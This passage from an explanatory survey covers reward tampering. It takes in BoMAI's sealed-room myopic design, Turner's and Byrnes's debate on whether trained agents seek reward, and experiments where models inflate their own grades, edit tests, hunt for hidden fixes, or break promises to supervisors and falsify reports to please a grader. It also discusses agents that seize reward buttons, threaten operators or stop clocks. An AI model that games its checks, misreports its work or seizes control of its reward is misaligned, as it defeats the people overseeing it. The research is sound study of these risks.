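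Demski's sequel, *Stable Pointers to Value II*, divides the problem into an easy part and a hard part. The easy part is to stop an agent from tampering with the system that scores its plans, which the observation-utility maximiser does. The hard part is to define how much people like a plan in a way that the agent can't manipulate. Adding uncertainty about the utility function doesn't solve the hard part, because the designers still have to say what would count as evidence.

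The sequel illustrates the difficulty with an agent that learns what "building a bridge" means from examples that people have labelled. The agent has a good model of the world, so it knows that a video of a bridge is not a bridge. But "situations that people labelled as bridge-building" fits the examples at least as well as "bridge-building" does, and fits them better if somebody mislabels one. No further example can favour the intended meaning, because people would have to label the same situation as both a bridge and not a bridge. AIXI has the same problem distinguishing the task from the button press.

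Demski suggests changing the kind of feedback people give. They could judge the agent's hypotheses directly, or classify imaginary cases, such as a world where somebody builds a bridge and nobody is there to label it. That case distinguishes "bridge-building" from "what people labelled as bridge-building", because only the first happens in it. For this to work, the agent would have to describe its hypotheses and imaginary worlds in terms people understand, which Demski regards as a large, separate unsolved problem.

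## Making seizure of the reward unprofitable

The reward button argument works only if seizing the button yields more reward than doing the assigned work. Designers could therefore leave the agent maximising reward and try to make that premise false. The most detailed attempt is BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), a variant of AIXI that Michael Cohen, Badri Vellambi and Marcus Hutter introduced in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* and that Cohen and colleagues developed further in 2021. "Myopic" means that the agent counts only rewards in the near future.

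### Counting one episode at a time

BoMAI runs in episodes of m steps each. It is sealed in a room with a human operator, who reads the text it produces, types replies and enters a reward between 0 and 1 at each step. If the operator opens the door early, the remaining steps of the episode all get a reward of 0. BoMAI chooses its actions to maximise the total reward of the current episode and gives later episodes no weight.

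Suppose the operator asks for advice on keeping an office tidy. BoMAI could include an instruction that would lead the operator, once outside, to build a machine that takes over the reward. But by then BoMAI would have received every reward it counts, so the plan would gain it nothing. In the earlier example, a short horizon protected the reward button only because the robot needed time to seize it. With BoMAI, a plan that runs through the outside world always finishes too late, however capable the agent is.

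BoMAI can still learn from all its earlier episodes. Cohen explained on Hear This Idea that how far ahead an agent maximizes reward is a separate choice from how much of its past it learns from.

### A mentor instead of trial and error

BoMAI leaves exploration to a second person, the mentor, who sometimes chooses all the actions for a whole episode. BoMAI updates its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The chance that the mentor takes over is:

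probability of a mentor episode = η × expected information gain (or 1, if that is smaller)

Here η (eta) is a constant that the designers choose, and the information gain measures the expected change in BoMAI's beliefs if the mentor takes over. Suppose BoMAI assigns equal probability to two hypotheses, and one mentor episode would show which is true. The expected gain is 1 bit, so with η = 0.5 the mentor takes over half the time. Once BoMAI assigns 99% probability to one hypothesis, the expected gain is about 0.08 bits and the mentor takes over 4% of the time.

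Cohen and colleagues prove that the squares of these probabilities have a finite expected sum, because BoMAI starts with finite uncertainty and so has only a finite amount to learn. For example, a probability of 1/i in episode i would meet this condition. The mentor would then take over seven or eight times in the first thousand episodes, and about 14 times in the first million.

The main result about BoMAI's ability is that it eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would, to within any margin, provided the true environment and the mentor's policy are among its hypotheses. The proof uses the falling exploration rate. BoMAI stops calling on the mentor only when it expects to learn little from doing so, which means it already predicts the results of the mentor's actions accurately. It also learns to predict the results of its own actions. Since it picks the policy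 that looks best under its most probable model of the world, it can't keep choosing one that is clearly worse than the mentor's.

Hutter's heaven and hell example is consistent with this result, because the theorem compares BoMAI's reward with what the mentor would earn from BoMAI's present position, which an earlier mistake may already have made worse. Cohen and colleagues speculate that BoMAI would far outperform the mentor, since people probably never learn everything their observations could teach them.

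### What BoMAI comes to believe about the outside world

BoMAI's ability doesn't guarantee its safety, because it has to learn that plans involving the outside world are useless to it. After the operator enters a reward, the computer stores the number in memory. BoMAI might suppose that its reward is whatever number is in memory, and that it could trick the operator into starting an outside process that later changes that number. If nobody has ever tampered with the memory, this hypothesis fits the history as well as the true one. As with the task program and the button program, the choice between them depends on the prior.

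Cohen and colleagues therefore use a prior that penalises memory. Each model of the world has a limited memory of ℓ cells that it can use during an episode, and an unlimited memory that it can use only between episodes. Every extra cell of the limited memory multiplies the model's initial weight by β, a number between 0 and 1:

initial weight ∝ β^ℓ (times a factor that depends on the model's program)

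An accurate model can compute what happened outside after the episode ends, because nothing outside affects the room during the episode. A model in which BoMAI's words change the outside world in a way that affects the same episode's reward has to track the room and the outside world at the same time. If this takes 20 extra cells, the model starts with about a millionth of the accurate model's weight when β is ½, and 10⁻²⁰ of it when β is 1/10.

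A model is "benign" if what it treats as reward doesn't depend on outside events that BoMAI caused during the same episode. An agent that plans with a benign model has no reason to influence the outside world. Cohen and colleagues prove that as β approaches 0, the probability that BoMAI eventually uses only benign models approaches 1.

This safety theorem needs a further assumption, called the Space Requirements Assumption, that any sufficiently accurate model that isn't benign uses more memory during an episode than the true environment does. The theorem also assumes that nobody has tampered with the computer.

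The theorem doesn't give a date by which BoMAI becomes safe. For the period before it does, Cohen and colleagues argue informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its reward, especially if the mentor demonstrated it. It would probably learn this long before it had learned enough about the outside world to make elaborate plans there.

A heavier memory penalty also has the drawback of raising the proven limit on the mentor's involvement. That limit is inversely proportional to the initial weight of the true environment, which the penalty lowers. If the true environment needs 1,000 cells, reducing β from ½ to ¼ raises the limit by a factor of roughly 10³⁰⁰. BoMAI might need far less help than the limit allows, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

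### Does a larger world take more memory?

Cohen and colleagues looked for evidence on a simpler version of their assumption, that modelling a larger environment takes more memory. They used the leaderboard of OpenAI Gym, a collection of simulated tasks such as balancing a pole or walking, as it stood in September 2019. For each of ten tasks, they took the agents that scored above the median and used a neural network, and picked the one that used the least memory. They measured memory by the width of the network's widest hidden layer, and the size of the environment by how many numbers describe its state:

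| Numbers describing the state | Tasks | Width of the widest layer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 4 | 1 | 24 |
| 6 | 1 | 64 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 and 128 |
| 11 | 2 | 64 and 110 |
| 24 | 2 | 400 and 1,600 |

The network widths mostly rise with the size of the environment, but this only weakly supports the assumption. The programmers chose the widths, and nobody checked whether smaller networks would have done as well. The two largest tasks have equally large states, yet one network was four times as wide as the other. The tasks are also unrelated, while the assumption is about adding an outside world to a room that the agent must model anyway. Cohen and colleagues don't claim to have settled the matter, and say the next step would be to compare an environment with a larger one that contains it.

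### What a short horizon gives up

An agent with a short horizon won't give up reward now for gains beyond that horizon. Suppose the can-collecting robot could spend an hour mapping the office and then clear twice as many cans on every later day. If it counts only the next hour's reward, it will never make the map. Lengthening the horizon fixes this but makes seizing the reward more attractive.

Cohen said on Hear This Idea that extending the horizon makes him nervous, although he finds it hard to imagine an agent taking over the world for the next hour's reward. He also warned that an agent might stop the clock that ends its hour. Designers who rely on a clock should therefore ask how long an agent would need to stop it, which is probably much less time than it would need to seize power.

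BoMAI can also help the world only through what the operator understands and takes out of the room. It still maximises reward, so it has a reason to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues consider this tolerable because people can experiment safely with an agent that has no incentive to affect the world outside the room. If a solution turns out to be faulty, for example, the operators can spend the next episode asking for the best argument against a newly proposed one.

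They worry more about blackmail. BoMAI could threaten to cause damage outside the room unless it gets a high reward, and it wouldn't care whether the damage then happened. They answer that BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who can defeat the threat by leaving the room and doing nothing. This works if the operator recognises the threat and doesn't give in.

They also suggest a variant that receives no reward. This agent writes a text about a possible event, the operator estimates how likely the event is, and the agent's score depends on the estimate's accuracy. If the event happens, an estimate of 90% scores −0.11 and one of 50% scores −0.69 (the natural logarithms of 0.9 and 0.5). This gives the agent a reason to inform the operator. It would still need the sealed room, because an agent that could act outside might replace the operator with a better forecaster.

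### Imitation and quantilisation

The 2022 paper by Cohen and colleagues discusses short horizons alongside four other remedies: imitation, quantilisation, risk aversion and inverse reinforcement learning.

An imitator predicts what a person would do in its place and does that. The online essay *Open Problems with Myopia* explains that such an agent should be safe in theory because a human would take only safe actions. The essay adds that the imitator should care only about matching the person now. Otherwise it might give somebody an overly simple plan, because a person carrying out a simple plan is easier to imitate later.

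The essay objects that any imperfect imitation would be unsafe. Even if an imitator departs from what the person would do in only one of every thousand actions on average, it has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in the next thousand. Most departures would probably be harmless, but a guarantee based on the person's good sense doesn't cover them.

A quantiliser picks at random from its better options instead of taking the best one. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea, and Everitt and colleagues applied it to their problem of false rewards. Suppose a robot knows of 200 places with genuine rewards above 0.8 and ten where a faulty sensor shows a reward of 1. A maximiser goes to one of the ten, while a quantiliser that chooses at random among all 210 has a 4.8% chance of doing so.

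This protection depends on false rewards being rare among the good options. If the designers raise the threshold until only 20 of the genuine places qualify, the chance of picking a false one rises to a third. Repeated choices also increase the risk. A robot that chose afresh among the 210 places every day would have a 77% chance of picking a false one within 30 days. If one of those choices gave it lasting control of the reward button, good choices on the other 29 days would not make up for it.

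### Risk aversion

Cohen has also designed an idealised agent that is pessimistic about its plans. As he explained on Hear This Idea, it keeps a set of plausible models that fit its experience, and judges each plan by the one that predicts the lowest reward. If the set is large enough, some model will predict a bad result for any radically new plan.

Suppose the can-collecting robot has 100 steps left and has worked honestly for so long that all its models predict a total reward of 60 for continuing. One model, with 90% of the weight, predicts 98 for seizing the button, and another, with 10%, predicts 0. AIXI would value seizure at the weighted average, 88.2, and try it. The pessimist values it at the lower prediction, 0, and keeps collecting cans.

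The pessimist may also turn down good ideas for the same reason. If a new way of collecting cans would probably earn 90 but has a 10% chance of jamming the robot for good, the robot will refuse it. The designers could tell it to ignore models with less than 15% of the weight, but it would then accept both the new method and the seizure. Cohen said he was also trying to build a practical version, but that something in it wasn't working.

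Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes a different kind of risk aversion, in which each extra unit of resources is worth less to the AI than the one before. Such an AI would prefer a guaranteed $40 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. People could then pay a misaligned AI not to rebel, since it would often prefer a likely modest payment to an unlikely victory.

This makes seizing the reward button less attractive but doesn't rule it out. Suppose the robot values a total reward at its square root. With 100 steps left, honest work is then worth √60 and a successful seizure √98, so the robot will try to seize the button only if it thinks its chance of success is above 78%, compared with 61% if it simply maximises reward.

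### Inverse reinforcement learning

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent infers a reward function from what people do. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) applies the same idea to the reward function that the designers wrote. The agent treats that function as evidence of what the designers wanted in the situations they had in mind, and acts cautiously elsewhere. Suppose the designers give a robot a reward of 1 for each container cleared, and test this rule only in an office with soda cans. A robot that took the rule literally would also clear flower vases, but one that used inverse reward design would be cautious with them because the rule gives it little evidence about vases.

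The evidence may be false here too. Everitt and colleagues constructed a case in which an agent always misreads a person's action in one state. But that case is much more contrived than the ones that defeat an ordinary reward maximiser, so they think agents of this kind may be less vulnerable.

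## Do trained agents want the button pressed?

AIXI maximises reward by definition, but the neural networks behind language models and many game-playing programs contain no formula that adds up future rewards. Training with reward adjusts the numbers inside a network, and the trained network might pursue reward, the task, or something else that happened to occur alongside both. The reward button argument applies directly only to a network that pursues reward.

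### What reward does to a network

Africa and Ting trained their self-grading models with REINFORCE, a simple method from 1992. The network gives each action a probability and picks one at random. The training program then compares the reward with a running average of past rewards:

change to the network = learning rate × (reward − average) × the direction that makes the chosen action more likely

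Suppose a robot is equally likely to put a piece of trash in the can or to wander off, and its network has one adjustable number for each action. The learning rate is 1 and the average reward is 0.5. If the robot puts the trash in the can and receives a reward of 1, the probability that it does the same next time rises from 50% to 62%. If it wanders off and receives 0, the probability that it wanders off again falls from 50% to 38%.

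This calculation uses the reward once and then discards it, and the network doesn't need to predict it. The method directly strengthens only actions that the robot has taken. Suppose the robot can reach its own reward button and hits it by accident once in 10,000 steps on average. There is a 61% chance that it won't press the button in 5,000 steps of training, in which case no update will have rewarded pressing. AIXI could plan to press the button without ever having tried it. But over a million steps, the robot would hit the button about 100 times by accident alone, and each press would make the next more likely.

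### Turner's trash robot

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that this difference undermines much of the worry about reward buttons. In its example, a person presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a trash can. At those moments the network is processing trash, cans and arm movements, so each press strengthens the computations that recognise trash and put it away. Turner calls the button a "cognition-updater", because the word "reward" suggests something the robot must enjoy.

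Suppose the robot later becomes capable enough to understand that pressing the button would trigger an update, and that the update would make it press the button more often. Turner sees no reason why it would press the button. Past updates strengthened its tendency to put trash away, and a robot that wants a tidy future can predict that a robot fixated on its button would leave the trash where it is. It therefore leaves the button alone, much as Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent preserves its utility function.

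One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that seek reward. Turner replies that training selects just as strongly for agents that seek anything else that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours agents that head for red objects as much as agents that seek reward.

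*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a well-known experiment that fits this reply. Researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin, which was usually at the end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. It gave up reward it could have had, so it was not a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, but it wasn't pursuing the designers' goal either.

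Another objection cites theorems showing that some learning methods eventually find the policy with the highest reward. Turner answers that the conditions of these theorems don't hold in the real world, where an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself. If the conditions did hold for people, everyone would travel to the other side of the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug.

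Turner allows that a trained agent could seek reward. If an agent already acts because it expects reward, each success will strengthen that motive. Many people seem to care about reward a little, and Turner thinks most would choose pleasure without pizza over pizza without pleasure. Turner also accepts that an early accidental press of the button could start a habit, and advises designers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do.

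The programmers could lose control of the button even if Turner is right. In a footnote to the essay, the researcher Quintin Pope says the AI would probably want control of the button to prevent changes to its values that it wouldn't endorse. Turner's robot might therefore take the button to keep anybody from pressing it.

### How wide is the exception?

Turner agrees that AIXI would kill people and seize its reward, unless the reward were something like a constant. But Turner considers this irrelevant in practice, knowing of no real training method that approaches AIXI in the limit. In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay's claims to methods like REINFORCE, which adjust a policy directly without learning a model of the world. Turner later said that the lesson applies more widely, but not to systems that get most of their power from explicit search on an explicit reward criterion,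 since these, like AIXI, do optimise reward.

Several critics think that the exception covers much more. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, expects training to favour reward-seeking in any system that understands the world well. A policy of doing whatever brings reward tends to outperform a policy of doing the task, because it also does well when the task and the reward call for different actions. For example, if the person with the button can't see behind a cabinet, a robot that hides trash there gets the same presses for less work.

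Steve Byrnes, who studies AI designs that resemble the brain, replied that other features of training might favour the task policy even if that policy earned slightly less reward. A capable agent that already cared about the task might also avoid experiences that would change its goal. Christiano doubted that gaps in an agent's experience could preserve the task policy unless the reward matched the task perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

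Wei Dai, another commenter, described how the change might begin. Suppose a curious agent can see its reward as one of its inputs. It notices that the reward depends on its behaviour and considers trying to raise it. Even if it decides against this, a slight adjustment to the network would reverse the decision and increase the reward, so training might make that adjustment. Pope objected that training can't reinforce a choice the agent never makes. A third commenter thought that the agent would probably get hooked the first time it tried harder for reward.

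*When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question on the same forum, asks for proofs or experiments showing which algorithms optimise reward. A dispute between Turner and the writer gwern about programs like AlphaZero, which plays Go and chess, prompted the question. AlphaZero combines a network that evaluates positions with a search through possible moves. Turner doesn't count it as a reward optimiser, because the network plays very well without the search, and the search relies on the network's evaluations instead of looking up the reward directly.

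Gwern answers that the network is only a store of approximate search results. A deeper search corrects more of the network's mistakes, and in the limit it reaches finished games and their true rewards. Gwern also points out that such programs, when ahead, give up pieces or territory if this makes winning more certain. A program that valued captures for their own sake would not do that.

The two disagree partly about whether to judge AlphaZero as it runs or by what it would do with unlimited search. Neither view implies that AlphaZero would tamper with its reward, because it searches only over moves on a board. But an office robot that searched through a learned model of its building could find the button there.

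Gwern also extends the exception to language models, because they learn from text written by people who plan. In this view, a sufficiently capable model would optimise reward even if its training method were as simple as REINFORCE. One reader replied that they were a counterexample, because they would not leave their family to spend the rest of their life in a machine that supplied pleasant experiences.

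### Wanting the button pressed

Byrnes agrees with Turner that reward doesn't have to become an agent's goal, but thinks a reward button easily could. Byrnes's *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading* describes an agent that learns a model of the world, learns how much to value the things in that model, and plans accordingly. A separate process keeps adjusting these values to match the rewards that arrive.

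What the agent ends up valuing depends on what gets credit for each reward. Byrnes expects credit to go mainly to whatever comes just before an unexpected reward. Once the agent can predict a reward well, an explanation it learns later gets little credit, even if the agent understands it perfectly. For instance, a child who already knows that candy is good doesn't start craving certain brain signals after learning that they accompany it. In that article, Byrnes concluded that a robot trained with a remote-control reward button "might or might not" want to take the button.

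In 2025 Byrnes considered a design that would make the outcome much more predictable. The designers connect the agent's reward to a physical button on a wall, let the agent see the button, remove its other drives, and let it keep learning for as long as it runs. Byrnes expects that after only a few presses the agent will want people to press the button, much as a person can come to want an addictive drug after a few doses.

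The can-collecting robot shows why the press could come to matter more than the task. Suppose somebody presses the button after 60% of the cans the robot clears, and each press brings a reward of 1. The robot learns to expect 0.6 from a cleared can and 1 from a press. After clearing a can, it does better than it expected if the press comes and worse if it doesn't. The robot therefore learns to value a press more than a cleared can.

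Wanting presses is different from wanting reward. Eating brings a hungry person reward, but the person wants food. Similarly, an agent that wants presses might see no point in overwriting the reward number in its memory, because that wouldn't push the button down. Byrnes thinks the agent probably wouldn't come to want reward itself, but doesn't rule this out.

Byrnes thinks it is unusually easy to make an agent want the button pressed, because a press is conspicuous and always comes just before the reward, whereas "being helpful" is an abstraction that the learning process might easily miss. Byrnes also assumes enough security that the agent can get a press only by doing what people ask. People could then promise to press the button if, say, the agent earned a billion dollars honestly, and wait a year before pressing it while lawyers and accountants checked how the agent had earned the money.

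Byrnes still calls this a terrible plan, because the security would eventually fail and the agent could then seize the button, as AIXI would. Asking the agent for a better way to align AI wouldn't reliably help, because people would press the button for any plan that convinced them, whether or not it worked. They could have two such agents criticise each other's plans, but both agents would gain from controlling the buttons.

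Hiding the button might stop the agent from valuing presses, and would make the set-up more like Turner's, where reward directly follows the task. Even so, Byrnes expects an agent trained this way to learn that getting caught is bad rather than that misbehaving is bad.

Some readers doubted that the desire for presses would last. People addicted to drugs often wish they weren't, so a sufficiently intelligent agent might treat the desire as foreign and remove it. It might also come to want something similar to a press, such as the internal state that a press causes. Byrnes replied that an addict's wish to quit comes from other desires, which this design removes. He also said that continual learning would correct odd substitutes because they would bring no reward. Another reader asked whether the agent might also keep values it had formed on the way to getting presses.

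Another comment suggested that this kind of addiction could be more dangerous in an AI than in a person. Drugs tend to weaken people, which limits the harm addicts can do, but reward could keep making an AI more capable. One reader, however, thought that reward-seeking AIs might be safer for a while than AIs with secret long-term aims, especially if they cared only about the reward in their current task.

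### Learning where the reward came from

Yoshua Bengio and his co-authors argued in 2025 that tampering with its reward is the correct lesson for an agent to draw from its training. A simple agent may only associate reward with satisfying people's requests. An agent that understands computers and machine learning can find a deeper explanation, which is that a high number appeared in a certain memory location each time it succeeded. It can then infer that writing to that location would be enough to succeed at any future task. Doing so would also bring the maximum reward at every step, even when nobody had asked for anything.

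They add that a trained agent keeps acting for the rewards it learned to expect, even if none arrive after deployment. Ending training would therefore not remove the danger.

The same inference leads AIXI from the task to the button, and a capable system could well make it. But Bengio and his co-authors apply it to an agent already motivated by reward. Turner's robot could reach the same conclusion about the memory location and still have no motivation to act on it. The argument covers what a reward-seeker would do once it understood its situation, but not whether training produces reward-seekers.

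### Models that control their own grades

In Africa and Ting's experiment, models inflated the grades that served as their own reward. The experiment shows how a language model can learn to interfere with a measurement without any understanding of reward. They trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, for 500 rounds each on three tasks: writing summaries, doing single-digit arithmetic, and judging whether film reviews were positive.

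The inflation was worst on summaries, where quality is hardest to judge. On film reviews, the gap between grade and accuracy was only about 0.20. When the grade didn't affect the reward, the gap was close to zero or negative on reviews and arithmetic. Tampering didn't always stop a model from doing the task, since Mistral still got about 75% of the arithmetic right while inflating its grades.

Africa and Ting also prove that tampering is the better choice if it is always available and always brings a reward of 1, while honest work brings at most r, which is less than 1. An agent that chooses honest work for one step then gives up at least 1 − r in reward, however steeply it discounts later rewards. A robot that seized a physical button had to give up some reward and risk getting caught, so it needed a long enough horizon to make tampering worthwhile, but these models could give themselves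 a high grade without that loss or risk.

Inflating the grades clearly interferes with the measurement, but it doesn't show a motive to obtain reward. REINFORCE makes high grades more common whenever high grades bring high reward, even in a network that has no representation of what a grade is.

### Cheating on tests

An older study, *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) by Carson Denison and colleagues, tested whether language models would tamper with a reward process. Højmark and colleagues cite it in connection with the danger that a model might seize its reward process. Bengio and his co-authors describe it as evidence that advanced models were capable of weak forms of reward tampering in engineered scenarios. Such tampering interferes with the measurement, but the study provides little evidence of how often models would attempt it elsewhere, or why.

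In other experiments, models score well on a poor measure without altering it. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) converts small grid worlds into text. Each has a visible reward and a hidden score for safe behaviour. Without any training on these worlds, leading models earned high visible reward but failed on the hidden score. In one world they scored well on safety only because they had misunderstood the situation.

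Further training with reward didn't correct this in models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. They settled on a strategy that earned high reward before they had come across the safe one, and encouraging them to explore didn't solve the problem. This supports Turner's point that training can only strengthen what a system has tried, though here that meant the models never learned the intended behaviour.

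*Countdown-Code* (2026) lets coding models change both the program they are supposed to write and the test that checks it. A model that edits the test is interfering with the measurement. The paper attributes this cheating to the incentives in the environment and a badly chosen reward, and distinguishes it from scheming, which requires deliberate deception.

*Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) examined what coding models do when cheating can't succeed. The models had to fix real software in an environment from which the solution could not leak, yet nearly every model tried to recover it. They searched the project's history for the official fix, inspected the database behind that history, and looked through the computer for a newer copy of the program or the hidden tests. They did this mostly on the hardest problems, and some went much further than others.

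Copying a fix would exploit a poor measure, because passing the tests was supposed to show that the model had solved the problem. Gui thinks the models learned this shortcut in earlier training environments that did leak answers. That would fit Turner's account, in which past reward leaves habits that continue after they stop earning reward. But a model that wanted to pass the tests by any means might run the same searches.

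In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported that rewarding a model for cheating on tasks, known as reward hacking, can affect its behaviour well outside those tasks. According to Højmark and colleagues, training that rewarded cheating openly increased misaligned behaviour in unrelated situations. Telling the model during training that the cheating is acceptable reduces the effect but does not eliminate it. The broader change suggests that the models learned more than specific ways to cheat, but it does not show that they came to want reward.

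*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests a related remedy. The models first trained on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. They then trained on a set containing 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, which a model can pass by stopping the program before the tests run or by writing the expected answers into its code. The documents did not protect the models from the broader misalignment.

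### Changing what a model believes about its grader

None of these experiments distinguishes a model that wants high grades from one that has learned tricks for getting them. A model that wants high grades can behave exactly like a well-intentioned one, as long as its grader rewards the right things. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI therefore changed what models believed their graders wanted and tested whether the models' behaviour changed too.

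They trained two copies of the same model, each on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader preferred one coding style and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If both copies then wrote in the style their grader supposedly preferred, they were following the grader's preference over the users'.

The contrast was necessary because an earlier attempt had failed. When the documents described only one party's preference, models assumed that others shared it, so a helpful model and a reward-seeker could react the same way. Those documents also never described an AI following anyone's preference, so the models had no example to copy.

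To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a particular party. One trained to please graders used the grader's preferred style much more often, and the two copies differed by 81 percentage points when users wanted the opposite. The method worked less well for a model trained to please users, which still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four tests. The researchers attributed this to weak training and the original model's leaning towards the grader.

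They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more strongly with the grader. Their choices in conflicts between other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

The researchers also tried the method on honesty. A model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often it did so:

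| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task and leadership wants honesty | Documents say the reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points in the early version to 78 in the late one. The gap was also much larger for the late version in a second test, where it could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. In one transcript, the late version recalled that leadership treated any broken promise as a serious failure, reasoned that it would probably be graded on whether the tests passed, and broke its promise.

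Training models to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had rewarded two models for passing tests that the models could edit. After this training, the average gap in favour of the grader's coding style rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so these models had apparently learned something more general about satisfying graders.

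This is the most direct evidence so far of a motive to obtain reward, or at least approval from whatever assigns it. It fits Christiano's prediction better than Turner's, because more training with reward made o3 more responsive to what it believed the grader wanted. But Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for its own sake or uses it for something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals. The late version of o3 also did what it thought the grader wanted and did not try to take control of the grader, whereas an agent like AIXI would seize control of the reward once it expected that to bring more reward than pleasing the grader.

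Some evidence from the internals of newer models points the same way. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that in about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8 showed internal signs of being aware of a grader that neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned. In Claude Fable 5, interfering with the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. This makes it less likely that talk of graders in a model's reasoning is unconnected to its behaviour, though it doesn't settle whether the model values the reward itself.

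The trend over training comes from a single run of one model, and most of the tasks were short. The documents also needed a lot of adjustment before they reliably changed behaviour, so a model that showed no effect might not have absorbed them. More capable models may recognise that they are being tested. GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between grader and users as a test and wrote code in the users' style. In another transcript, a model decided to side with the users because it expected graders to reward that, so it looked well-intentioned while trying to please its grader.
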